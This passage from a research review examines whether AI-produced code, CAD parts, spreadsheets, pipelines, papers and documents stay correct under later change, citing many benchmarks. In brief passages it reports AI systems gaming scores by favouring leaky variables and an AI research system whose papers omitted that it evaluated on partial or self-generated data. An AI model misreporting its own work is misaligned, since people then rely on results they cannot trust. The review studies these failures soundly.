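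How long code survives may also depend more on which file it is in than on who wrote it. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same dataset, found that a file's size and recent history predicted later changes better than the content of the AI-written code did. Developers will probably keep changing a file that they edit often, even if its code is well written.

### Projects before and after adopting Cursor

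Researchers can also compare whole projects over time, without determining whether a person or an AI wrote each line. GitClear, which sells software for analysing code changes, published some of the earliest such figures. Its reports cover millions of changed lines and suggest that developers now revise new code more often, copy and paste more, and move less code to places where they can reuse it.

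These figures come from a vendor, and Kadam declines to use them as evidence for or against any technique. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that GitClear compared periods before and after Copilot arrived without identifying which code AI wrote. Anything else that changed in those years could have contributed to the differences. Mao and colleagues did identify AI-written code, and found duplication in 14% of its lines, compared with 28% of the matched human-written lines.

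*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger design, difference-in-differences, to study Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The method takes the change in an outcome in projects that adopted Cursor and subtracts the change over the same months in similar projects that did not. This removes the effects of lasting differences between the projects and of trends that affect all of them, provided the two groups would have changed in parallel without Cursor.

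The study covers 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 other projects with similar activity histories. He and colleagues dated each adoption to when a Cursor configuration file first appeared in the repository. The table shows the average effect after adoption.

| Outcome | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | 4.4 |
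| Lines added per month | +28.6% | 13.7 |
| SonarQube warnings | +30.3% | 6.7 |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | 4.8 |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | 7.6 |

The effects on commits and duplication could be due to chance. In the first month, projects made 55% more commits and added three to five times as many lines, but after the second month there was no significant gain in speed. Warnings and complexity stayed higher for the six months the researchers tracked.

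The warning and complexity figures are totals for the whole project, so they grow as the project grows. In a further analysis that accounted for size, He and colleagues found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and a 9% increase in complexity. Most of the extra burden therefore seems to come from having more code rather than worse code, as in Shore's argument about maintenance costs.

The further analysis also found that projects add fewer lines after their complexity or warnings increase, which is some of the little evidence from real projects that structural metrics predict later work. But this effect is too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared, because complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel the gain. He et al. think many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing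 Cursor's configuration files, although they may just have been working hardest in those months.

A configuration file shows only that someone in the project tried Cursor. Nearly half of the adopting projects may also have used other AI tools. This probably makes the effects look smaller, and they were indeed stronger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files had made at least 80% of the commits.

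Differences between the projects are harder to account for. A team may adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, and the new code would have added warnings and complexity anyway. The researchers found no sign that adopters were already diverging from the other projects before adoption, but a team's plans would not show up in its repository until work began. Most of the projects were also small. Half had three contributors or fewer, and a company with compulsory reviews might have caught more of the problems.

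### A company that doubled its pull requests

Hao He and two other researchers from the Cursor study later examined such a company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer.

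The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Comparing developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest came from changes that affected everyone at once, which may also include AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers were not reaching the target just by splitting up their work.

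The company had more reverts (pull requests that undo earlier work) than before, but they made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. In a model that follows each developer over time, pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8 and reverts by a factor of 1.4. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and unlike most of the open-source studies, it doesn't depend on recognising which code AI wrote.

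Revert rates are weak evidence about quality that only shows up later. Developers revert a change when they notice serious trouble soon and undoing the change is easier than repairing it. They rarely revert code that works but is hard to extend. If AI makes repairs easier, developers may also patch faulty changes that they would once have reverted.

Pull requests that fix bugs increased 2.6 times, while those that add features increased 2.1 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found that in the 7 or 14 days after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. But two weeks is a short time, since in the open-source changes that Patel and colleagues collected, the repair typically came after about three months.

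People also had fewer chances to notice problems. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company added AI reviewers to handle the extra load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Faults that only a careful human reader would have caught are now more likely to be in the code, without yet appearing in the count of reverts. He et al. therefore say they cannot rule out harm to maintainability.

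## Design files, spreadsheets and data pipelines tested by change

Repository histories record only the changes that people happened to make, and a fault can stay hidden until somebody makes a change that exposes it. In a change test, the tester deliberately alters one of an output's inputs or parameters, recomputes the result and compares it with the expected one. The test doesn't require a successor to rewrite the output, so a program can repeat it thousands of times.

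Suppose a spreadsheet lists costs of 300, 400 and 500 in cells B2 to B4 and a total of 1,200 in B5. In one version, B5 contains the formula `=SUM(B2:B4)`, and in the other it contains the typed number 1,200. The two sheets look identical, so a grader who checks only the total will pass both. If a tester then changes B3 from 400 to 450, the first sheet shows 1,250 and the second still shows 1,200.

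One change may not be enough to reveal a fault. The formula `=B2+B3+500` also gives 1,250, and its fault appears only when B4 changes. The tester must also know the right answer. If B5 held a spending limit that management had fixed at 1,200, the typed number would be right and the formula wrong. Finally, a change test covers only modifications that consist of entering a new value, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to add a second currency to the sheet.

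### Design intent

Engineers have worried about this problem for decades because they often reuse old designs. In parametric computer-aided design (CAD), a file stores the steps that build a part, with editable dimensions. Most parts start from a sketch, a flat outline of lines and arcs that the software extends into a solid. Constraints fix relationships between these elements, such as keeping two lines parallel. Later steps add features such as holes and rounded edges, which may depend on earlier features.

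Design intent is the way a part should change when somebody edits a dimension. For example, two designers might each draw a plate 100 mm wide with a hole in the middle, one placing the hole 50 mm from the left edge and the other tying it to the plate's midpoint. If somebody widens the plate to 120 mm, the first hole stays at 50 mm, now off-centre, while the second moves to 60 mm. The second design is right if the hole should stay central, and the first is right if the hole has to meet a bolt 50 mm from the left edge. The original shape doesn't show which one was intended.

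Camba, Contero and Company (2016), in *Parametric CAD Modeling*, compared three published strategies for organising a part's features:

- Horizontal modelling attaches every feature to reference planes, so that no feature depends on another.
- Explicit reference modelling allows dependencies but keeps them few, and places each dependent feature close to the one it depends on.
- Resilient modelling puts features in a set order, from the main body through the details to the rounded edges, and names them by purpose.

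The researchers modeled the same parts using each strategy and timed engineering students changing some of the dimensions. For the simplest part, they also used a typical model made by a student who had learned none of the strategies. The table shows the average time in seconds.

| Part | Student's model | Horizontal | Explicit references | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever support | 630 | 287 | 240 | 115 |
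| Tank cover | not tested | 638 | 536 | 225 |
| Housing | not tested | 899 | 778 | 245 |

The lever support gives the cleanest comparison, because each of the 92 students edited only one version. For the other two parts, every student edited the horizontal version first and the resilient version last, so practice may explain some of the difference. The lever support test was still not entirely fair, because the three formal versions started from sketches that the researchers had prepared for changes to the radius in question, and only the resilient version had descriptive feature names.

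When students resized the tank cover, the horizontal version lost some of the ribs on the cover's underside without reporting an error. The other two versions reported errors in the ribs, which showed the students what to repair.

In *How Does the Modeling Strategy Influence Design Optimization and the Automatic Generation*, Aranburu, Cotillas and colleagues (2022) replaced the students with a program that tried every combination of several dimensions. The table shows how many variants rebuilt without an error. Where the researchers had built two versions with the same strategy, the table gives the better one.

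| Part | Variants | Horizontal | Explicit references | Resilient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 1,729 | 49 | 1,297 | 1,297 |
| Pump housing | 3,889 | 100 | 1,189 | 262 |
| Steering knuckle | 1,297 | not built | 15 | 1 |
| Bell housing | 973 | not built | 33 | 30 |

The researchers then checked by hand whether the rebuilt variants had kept their design intent, using random samples when there were too many to check. With the horizontal strategy, only 1 of the 49 connecting rods and 12 of the 100 pump housings had kept it. A test that only looked for error messages would have passed the other 136. With the other two strategies, all the connecting rods they checked kept their design intent, as did between 76% and 83% of the pump housings.

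For the two most complex parts, even files made by expert engineers following a careful method almost never rebuilt successfully after automatic changes. Rounded edges caused many of the failures, and when the researchers removed them, between 67% and 100% of the variants rebuilt. Some combinations of dimensions may also be geometrically impossible, so the rates are better for comparing strategies than for judging a single strategy.

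The best strategy seems to depend on whether a person or a program makes the change. Students were fastest with resilient models, but the program rebuilt 4.5 times as many pump housings from the explicit version as from the better of the two resilient versions.

### Training a model to constrain sketches

At Autodesk, which makes CAD software, Casey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD*, trained an AI model to add constraints to finished sketches. Autodesk's constraint solver, the program that works out where each line and arc must go, judged the results by five conditions:

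- Under-constrained: some part of the sketch can still move freely.
- Fully constrained: nothing can.
- Over-constrained: the sketch has more constraints than it has ways to move.
- Unsolvable: no arrangement satisfies all the constraints.
- Unstable: applying the constraints shifts some element into a different cell of a coarse grid, which means that the drawing has changed shape.

The starting model, Vitruvion, had learned from sketches by real users. The researchers first trained it further on good examples only. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for constraining more of the sketch and penalise it for the faults. The table includes two of the reinforcement learning methods they tried, and its last column gives the share of sketches that were fully constrained, solvable, stable and not over-constrained.

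| Model | Fully constrained | Stable | Met all the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitruvion | 8.9% | 92.2% | 8.5% |
| Trained on good examples | 34.2% | 92.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning (ReMax) | 79.8% | 75.8% | 62.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (RLOO) | 93.1% | 89.2% | 83.6% |

The 93% in the paper's summary somewhat overstates the model's performance, because about one in ten of its sketches became distorted. The true share of distorted sketches may be higher, since the grid has only four cells along each axis and the researchers saw distortions that it missed. Vitruvion scored low because only 8.27% of the human sketches in the dataset were fully constrained.

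None of these scores tests how a sketch responds to change. The solver checks the sketch when it first applies the constraints, before anybody edits a dimension, so both versions of the plate with the hole would get full marks. Casey and colleagues call full constraint a necessary first step and list explicit design intent as future work. They also left out symmetry constraints to simplify the task, although their own example of design intent is a sketch that should stay symmetrical. A sketch is only the start of a part, and Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReliCAD* that design intent also includes the dependencies between features and the order in which the designer builds them.

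### AI-written parts at new dimensions

*CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) applies change tests to whole parts. Eight models each wrote programs in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD, for 300 parts. Just over half of the parts come from *BenchCAD* (2026), a collection of 17,900 CAD programs. For each part, the evaluator varies one named parameter and rebuilds the part at the parameter's default value, at the limits of its valid range and at values in between. A part passes only if every rebuild gives a valid solid, the parameter controls the right feature, and the features that should stay the same do.

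In a separate task, the models edited an existing CAD file, and hidden checks looked for the requested change and for unwanted ones.

| Model | Valid part at default | Passed change test | Edited an existing part correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 41.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.3% | 41.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7% | 39.8% | 72.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.0% | 34.0% | 60.7% |
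| GLM-4.6V | 47.3% | 30.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3% | 31.6% | 70.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 29.3% | 16.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.3% | 6.3% | 61.7% |

Altogether, 1,030 of 2,400 programs produced a valid part, and 699 passed the change test. Roughly three in ten valid parts therefore failed once the parameter changed. (The figure is approximate because the evaluator could not run the test on 70 programs.)

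In one program, the parameter for the radius of a flange (a flat rim) also controlled the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. Every version of the part rebuilt, and a simulation of the forces on it ran without trouble. But at the smallest radius, the simulated stress was 3.43 megapascals, compared with 1.15 in the reference design. A picture of the part at its default size would not have revealed the fault.

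A change test can't replace the check at delivery. Only 432 of the valid parts met all the engineering requirements in the brief, so at least 267 of the parts that passed the change test had the wrong dimensions from the start.

Writing a part that is easy to change also seems to be a different skill from changing one. Mistral Medium 3.5 came seventh out of eight on the change test and third on editing. All of these models are several releases old, and each had one attempt with no chance to correct errors, so the rates themselves are probably out of date.

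Another weakness is that the method can test only the parameters a program exposes. *MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) raised and lowered each parameter in its system's programs by 10% and 25%, making 1,608 changes in all. The part rebuilt after 99.8% of them, but its shape changed after only 82.2%. Only 29.3% of the numbers that set the geometry could be changed through parameters. The others were fixed in the code, like the typed-in total in the spreadsheet.

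A system could do well on a test that changes its parameters by exposing almost none of them. Rafi, Jignasu and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, changed parameters by 10% and 50% and found that GPT-4o exposed only 0.1 parameters per part when it wrote the code directly. A high success rate on those few edits is little help to an engineer who needs to change another dimension, so a useful score has to count missing parameters as well as broken ones. *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) notes a similar gap in MIT's CADBench, which asks for editable code but does not require it to recover the original design intent.

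Change tests can also show which parts of an AI system matter for later edits. Cheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling*, built a system that turns a picture of a part into a CAD file. They increased every extrusion depth in the part (how far each sketch extends into a solid) by 10% and compared the result with a reference given the same edit. They then removed the system's components one at a time.

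One component ties new sketches to edges that already exist. Before the edit, average overlap with the reference was barely lower without this component, at 0.470 instead of 0.473 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the edit, 11% of the parts no longer rebuilt properly without it, compared with none for the full system. A developer who looked only at the finished shapes might have dropped the component as useless.

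Overlap is a coarse measure of whether the edit worked. If a plain block should grow from 10 mm to 11 mm but doesn't change, its overlap with the correct block is still 10/11, or 0.91. Measuring the edited dimension directly, as Singh and colleagues do, would catch the error.

### How many changes to try

Testing a part with more changes reveals more about it but leaves less time to test other parts. Yang, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out in *DepthBenchCAD* when the extra changes are worth the time. They wrote 16 changes for each design task before seeing any of the AI-written programs. Four alter a single parameter, four push values close to their limits, four alter several related parameters together, and four change the specification at a higher level.

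The aim is to estimate how often a system's parts fail. Suppose an evaluator uses q tasks, has the system write g programs for each, and tries k of the M = 16 changes on every program. The variance of the estimate, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth, is

variance = T/q + G/(qg) + (1/k − 1/M) × E/(qg)

T measures how much the failure rate varies between tasks, G how much it varies between programs for the same task, and E how much the outcome varies between changes to the same program. Trying more changes shrinks only the last term, which reaches zero when k is 16. But with a fixed budget, a larger k means fewer tasks or programs, so the first two terms grow.

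Yang and colleagues compared five systems. Testing each program with 16 changes instead of four cut the number of programs from 184 to 48 for the system whose programs were cheapest to generate, and increased the squared error of the estimate by 69%. For another system, whose programs cost 16 times as much to generate, the same increase in changes cut the number of tasks from 46 to 30 but reduced the error by 58%. This second system's results varied more between changes, and its programs were expensive enough to be worth testing thoroughly.

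An evaluator can't know these quantities in advance, and measuring them in full took two to six times as much work as the evaluation itself. Trying all 16 changes did about as well on average as the more elaborate plans. The calculation also applies only to average failure rates. An engineer about to use a particular part needs to know whether that part works, and should try every change that matters.

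### Web pages and graphics

Code for web pages has to survive redesigns, and *DesignBench* (2025) includes editing tasks. It has 900 web page samples, written in plain HTML and CSS or with the React, Vue or Angular framework. Models have to build pages from pictures, carry out nine types of edit and repair six categories of fault. In the editing task, as *TREAT* (2025) describes it, the model receives a picture of the original page, its code and a plain-language instruction, and returns the changed code.

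The benchmark supplies the code, so the score measures the model's skill as a successor, not the quality of pages it built. In the formula for latent quality, the benchmark varies the successor, a, and keeps the page, x, the same. To measure the quality of x, a researcher would have several models build the same page and then give each version to one successor with the same request.

*Phase-wise MLLM Tuning for Multi-framework WebUI Code Generation* (2026), which uses the DesignBench tasks, requires an edit to a web page to match the new design and to preserve the code that should not change. An AI judge gives a score from 0 to 10. On repairs, the paper's own model averaged 7.99 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 7.76, a gap too small to mean much with an AI judge.

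The same distinction applies to pictures. A logo file might define the company's colour once or repeat it in 40 separate shapes. A chart's bars might be generated from a table of figures or drawn as separate rectangles. In each case, the two versions look the same until someone changes the colour or the figures. The problem is more severe with 3D models. Rafi and colleagues note that systems that turn text into 3D shapes usually produce a fixed mesh, a surface made of many small flat pieces. A mesh has no parameter for a hole's diameter, so a change test has nothing to alter.

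### Spreadsheets

*SpreadsheetBench* (2024) grades whether a solution still works when the data changes. It has 912 instructions and 2,729 test cases, or about three versions of the workbook for each instruction, and it runs the same solution on every version. A solution that enters a total as 1,200 instead of calculating it fails on any version whose costs add up to something else.

But this tests the solution, which may be a script, and not the workbook the user ends up with. A script could add up the three costs and write the total into B5 as a plain number. It would get the right total in every version, but the user would have to keep the script and run it again after every change.

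*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) has larger and more realistic tasks. Financial experts built complete workbooks from company reports and other business data, then removed sections or planted errors for the AI system to fix. On average, each of the 321 tasks has 11.8 sheets and requires changes to 594 cells. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.89% overall. It completed 52.6% of the simpler templates and 34% of the financial models.

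Claude Opus 4.6 did worst at debugging, where the instructions don't reveal what is wrong or where. The planted errors include costs counted twice and formulas that point to the wrong cells. The model got about half of the affected cells right but fully repaired only 12 of 100 workbooks. A full repair requires every cell to match the experts' version, including the cells that needed no change. The researchers attribute most failures across the benchmark to agents inspecting too little of the workbook or editing the wrong cells. Someone who takes over a colleague's workbook faces much the same job, so these results are useful evidence of how well AI systems can take over other people's work.

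The benchmark is much weaker evidence about the workbooks that AI systems produce. It compares cell values with the experts', so a typed-in total and a formula score the same. A change test would be easy to add because the experts' workbooks contain working formulas. An evaluator could enter the same new figure in the AI's workbook and the expert's, recalculate both and compare the results again.

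*Back to the Future* (2026) focuses on the parts of a spreadsheet that should update when the data changes. It uses the histories of real workbooks to create tasks in which an agent adds formulas, charts, pivot tables (summaries that regroup the data) and rules for highlighting cells. In its example, a sheet calculates people's body mass index from their height and weight, highlights high values and plots the index against age. If somebody later corrects a height, the index, highlighting and chart should all update.

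### Data pipelines

A data pipeline is a program that regularly copies data from its sources, such as a shop's order system, and turns it into tables for analysis. It runs again and again on data that its author has never seen. A change test would cover the things that commonly go wrong:

- Schema change: the source renames a column, adds one or stores dates in a new format.
- Late data: an order from Monday arrives on Wednesday, after the pipeline has already calculated Monday's total.
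- Duplicated data: the source sends the same order twice.
- Rerunning: the pipeline stops halfway, and somebody starts it again.

A pipeline is safe to rerun if a second run on the same data leaves the tables unchanged. Suppose Monday's orders come to 1,200. One pipeline adds each day's orders to the end of a table, and another deletes any rows the table already has for that day before adding them. After one run, both tables show 1,200 for Monday. After a second run, the first pipeline's table shows 2,400 and the other still shows 1,200.

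The right result of a schema change may be an error message. If the source stops sending prices, a pipeline that halts is better than one that fills the column with zeros. Similarly, the CAD files that reported broken ribs were better than the one that lost them without reporting an error. The tester has to decide in advance which changes the pipeline should handle and which should stop it.

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can build whole extract, load and transform (ELT) pipelines. Its 100 tasks involve 835 source tables and 203 data models, the finished tables analysts would use. An agent has to connect to the sources, load the data into a warehouse (a database for analysis) and write the code that produces the finished tables.

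The benchmark grades the tables. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes two scores, the share of tasks in which all the source data loaded correctly and the share of data models whose columns match the right answer. It also found that errors in the benchmark had made agents look less capable than they were, the same problem OpenAI found in its coding benchmarks.

Correcting those errors makes the scores a better measure of the first result, but they still don't test how a pipeline handles change. Both scores compare tables with fixed answers, and neither involves altering the source and running the pipeline again. The pipeline that doubles Monday's orders on a second run could therefore get full marks. ELT-Bench provides good evidence about whether agents can build a pipeline that works once, but almost none about whether it will keep working. An evaluator could use the same 100 tasks to test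 this by running each pipeline twice, or by renaming a column between runs.

### Data leakage in machine learning

A predictive model can also look better at delivery than it will be in use because of data leakage. Developers normally train a model on some of their data and test it on the rest. Leakage occurs when the model learns from the test data or relies on facts that nobody will know when it makes a real prediction. For example, a model meant to predict on admission which patients will die in hospital might use a column listing treatments that doctors ordered days later. It would score very well on old records and much worse on new patients.

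A change test can detect some leakage. The tester changes a row of the test data and trains the model again with the same random settings. If the trained model comes out different, the test data has influenced it. This test would not catch leakage from a treatments column recorded after the moment of prediction, because that column is in the training data too. To catch that, the tester has to delete all data recorded after that moment and see how far the score falls.

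People make these mistakes often. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites Kapoor and Narayanan's count of 648 published papers with leakage errors, across 30 scientific fields. The worry about AI systems is that they write such models faster than anyone can review them. They also usually try many versions and keep whichever scores best, which favors leaky versions because leakage inflates their scores.

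*LeakBench* (2026) examined this in medicine, using one synthetic dataset and two sets of real hospital records, one covering 430,000 admissions. It compared conventional automatic methods with several kinds of AI agent and found that optimising the score reproducibly favoured variables that would not be available when the prediction is made. Its audit turns published guidelines for medical models into automatic checks, but the designers have not calibrated it against expert judgements. The study is better evidence that optimisation has this effect than of how many harmful models would result.

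Evidence from general-purpose agents is more anecdotal. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in programs written by two AI systems, AIDE and CatDB, with three examples from each. Both systems seem to reproduce bad habits from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The paper calls its check superficial, and six examples can't show how common the problem is. Outsiders can't easily measure that either, because most benchmarks publish scores but not the final code.

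*MLE-STAR* (2025), an agent that builds machine learning models, includes a leakage checker. Before the agent runs a program, a second AI component reads the code that prepares the data and rewrites it if it seems to use the test set. The treatments column could pass this check, because the code that loads it looks harmless and only someone who knows when doctors fill in the column can tell that it is a leak.

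*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes a controlled test of systems that carry out research and write it up as a paper. The researchers deliberately made 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data wrong. When 20% are wrong, a model that has learned the true rule should match only about 80% of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

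In the runs of one system, The AI Scientist v2, the researchers found none of the kinds of leakage they had defined. But some of the papers it generated did not mention that the system had run its evaluation on only part of the data, or on synthetic data it had made up. Neither the leakage test nor a reader of the paper could detect this. It would be discovered only when somebody reran the study on the original data and got a different result.

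## Writing, research ideas and proofs judged after use

A tester can check a spreadsheet by changing a number and recalculating, but to find out how good a research proposal or memo is, somebody has to run the proposed experiment, act on the memo or edit the document again. That is slow and expensive, so the studies are either small or replace the later user with a simulation.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

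In an earlier study, experts in natural language processing read research proposals without knowing who had written them, and rated an AI system's proposals as more novel than those of human researchers. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether the AI ideas also led to better research.

Forty-three researchers each received one idea, chosen at random from those on topics they knew. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written 19. The researchers had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper, and they spent an average of 103 hours doing so. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project received four or five reviews.

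The table compares these scores with the ones reviewers had given the same ideas on paper.

| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores. Overall, they went from 0.8 points ahead to 0.6 points behind.

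The evidence for the fall is much stronger than the evidence for the reversal. If each project counts once, the human ideas' lead after the experiments is not statistically significant on any score. It becomes significant on three of the four scores if all 181 reviews count as separate evidence, but several reviews of one paper are not independent tests of the idea.

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work. "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper," one wrote about an AI idea for reducing bias. After the experiments, reviewers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had raised before. One AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

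Some AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could do in three months. One included a plan for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement score. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Researchers made the same substitution with six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones. Leaving those six out doesn't change the main result.

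Other factors may also have distorted the results. Researchers spent about 113 hours on human ideas and 94 on AI ideas, which may have favoured the human ones, although reviewers rated the quality of the code equally. Of the 66 people who started, 23 dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons according to Si and colleagues. They excluded one idea because it was so vague that the participant had to invent the method, and excluding it makes the group it came from look better.

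Scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the AI ideas that had seemed most exciting tended to be somewhat less exciting afterwards. The excitement result is based on 24 AI ideas and could easily be inaccurate, but there is little sign that reading a proposal reveals which ideas will succeed.

All the ideas were about new ways of prompting language models, and a 2024 model wrote the AI ideas. A newer model might scope its experiments better. The second set of reviews was still an early judgement, made as soon as the paper was finished. Several participants developed their projects into paper submissions, but the study didn't track whether other researchers built on any of them.

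*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the overall mix of AI ideas with the mix in published papers, which doesn't require running experiments. The comparison can show whether AI systems favour different kinds of research from people, but not whether a particular AI idea would work.

### Documents edited and edited back

A set of accounts or a technical document may go through dozens of edits, and an error in one carries over into the next. To grade each version, an expert would normally have to prepare the right answer for every edit. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of edits that undo each other.

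In one pair of edits, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so any difference in content is damage. The model makes each edit in a new session and sees only the current files, so it can't look up the original. Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

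The DELEGATE-52 benchmark has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. For each field, a program breaks the document into meaningful parts and compares them with the original. In a recipe, for example, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. A model that changes 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg loses no points, but one that changes it to 800 g loses a lot.

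The table covers six of the 19 models and shows how much of the original content each one preserved. The last column gives the share of chains with at least one critical failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Chains with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
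| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

Critical failures account for at least 80% of the loss for every model, so the averages don't describe a typical document. About half of Claude Opus 4.6's chains got through all 20 edits without a critical failure, while the others lost a large part of their content at one or a few points. A user who checks the first two edits and finds nothing wrong has learned little about the next 18. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

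The damage grows with each edit, but more and more slowly. If every round trip had preserved the same share as the first, GPT-5.4 would have ended with 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, instead of 71.5%. One reason may be that most sets of documents have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so later rounds repeat earlier ones. The losses still continued, and GPT-5.4 was below 60% after 100 edits.

Scores fall more on long documents, and the gap grows as edits accumulate. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 0.7 points after two edits and 3.6 points after 20. Irrelevant files also lower scores, and GPT-5.4 finished at 77.8% without them. Giving it simple tools for running code and changing files lowered its final score to 68.3%.

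Laban and colleagues summarise the results by saying that leading models corrupt 25% of document content. The score depends on how much weight each part of a document has, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong.

The scores may be too high, because a model that carries out only the easy part of an instruction has less to undo, and an AI judge classed about 17% of the edits as partly done. On the other hand, nobody reviewed the documents between edits. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says that commercial systems can catch such errors with extra checks. It puts the damage from strong models at 19% to 34% on average, but under 1% for Python code.

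The Python figure is compatible with the benchmarks in which agents make their own code worse, because those agents were adding features, while the models here only rearranged existing code and put it back. Few models did as well outside Python. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. All the models tested are now several releases old, and OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in 16 months, so current models probably lose less.

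Reversible edits can't test open-ended rewriting, because "improve the style" has no exact opposite. This gap is serious because a rewrite can change what a text claims while barely changing its words. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that turns "roughly 1.5 percent water" into "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit has made a true claim false. The paper's test for such damage is to look for a situation that the original allows and the rewrite rules out, which works even if nobody knows the true value. For example, changing "often" to "always" fails the test because it rules out exceptions.

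An edit can also be correct but leave the rest of the document out of date. *LEDGER* (2026) includes 200 cases in which the system changes something that other passages refer to, such as a figure's caption, and must find every affected paragraph. Another 160 cases involve three to five edits that depend on one another. Like the web page tests in DesignBench, these cases measure the editor's skill, so they can't show whether a report with automatic figure numbers is easier to change than one with typed numbers.

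### Facts that must hold in later chapters

A model writing a long story has to build on what it wrote earlier. If a character loses an arm in chapter two, every later chapter has to be consistent with that, and a reader who judges each chapter separately may not notice when one isn't.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write up to 2,000 stories each, with a target of 8,000 to 10,000 words per story. An AI checker then searched for contradictions and had to quote both passages as evidence. In one story, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identity card.

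GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52 and MiniMax-M1 had 3.4. Stories that contradicted themselves about a date or time typically established the fact about 23% of the way through and contradicted it at about 49%. For confusions about who is narrating, the gap was much shorter, about 5% of the story. Models may therefore need better memory for dates and places, while checking neighbouring passages could catch confused narration.

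The real rates are probably higher, because the checker misses many contradictions. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 in 200 stories, the checker found 550. Two professional web novelists found only 171, but this is weak evidence that AI is better than people at the task. The writers earned a dollar per story and finished all 200 within two days. If each of them read every story, they read 100 a day, which is too many to read closely.

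Checking gets harder as stories get longer. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had models write stories of up to 100,000 words. When they tested an early version of their system, the AI judge listed a smaller share of the contradictions in longer texts. Its count per 10,000 words therefore fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by about 40% again by 100,000, although the stories had not become more consistent. Wan and Chen then told the judge to compare roughly the last 10,000 words with everything before them, and to report only contradictions that surface in those last words.

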